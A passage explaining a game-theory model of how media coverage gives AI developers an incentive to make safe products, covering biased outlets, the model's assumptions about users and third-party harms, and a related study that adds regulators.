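The model assumes that the good outlet's mistakes are random, but real outlets can be consistently too favourable or too critical. Let $s$ be the chance that an outlet recommends a safe product and $u$ the chance that it recommends an unsafe one. The condition for safety to pay becomes

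$$(s-u)\,b_c\,x > c_c$$

An outlet that praises every AI product has $s = u = 1$, and one that condemns every product has $s = u = 0$. In both cases the left side is zero, so developers gain nothing by being safe. Coverage gives them a reason to be safe only if reporters can tell safe products from unsafe ones.

The model also assumes that users listen to only one outlet, that they are free to refuse a product, and that they are the ones harmed if it is unsafe. The last two assumptions fail in many of the cases that worry policymakers. A job applicant can't refuse the program an employer uses to sort applications, and someone who avoids chatbots can still be hit by a cyberattack carried out with one. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out harms to wider society and that governments need to enforce safety as well. A related study, *Media and responsible AI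 governance* (2025), adds regulators to the model. Reporters can investigate the regulators too, which gives regulators a reason to do their job.
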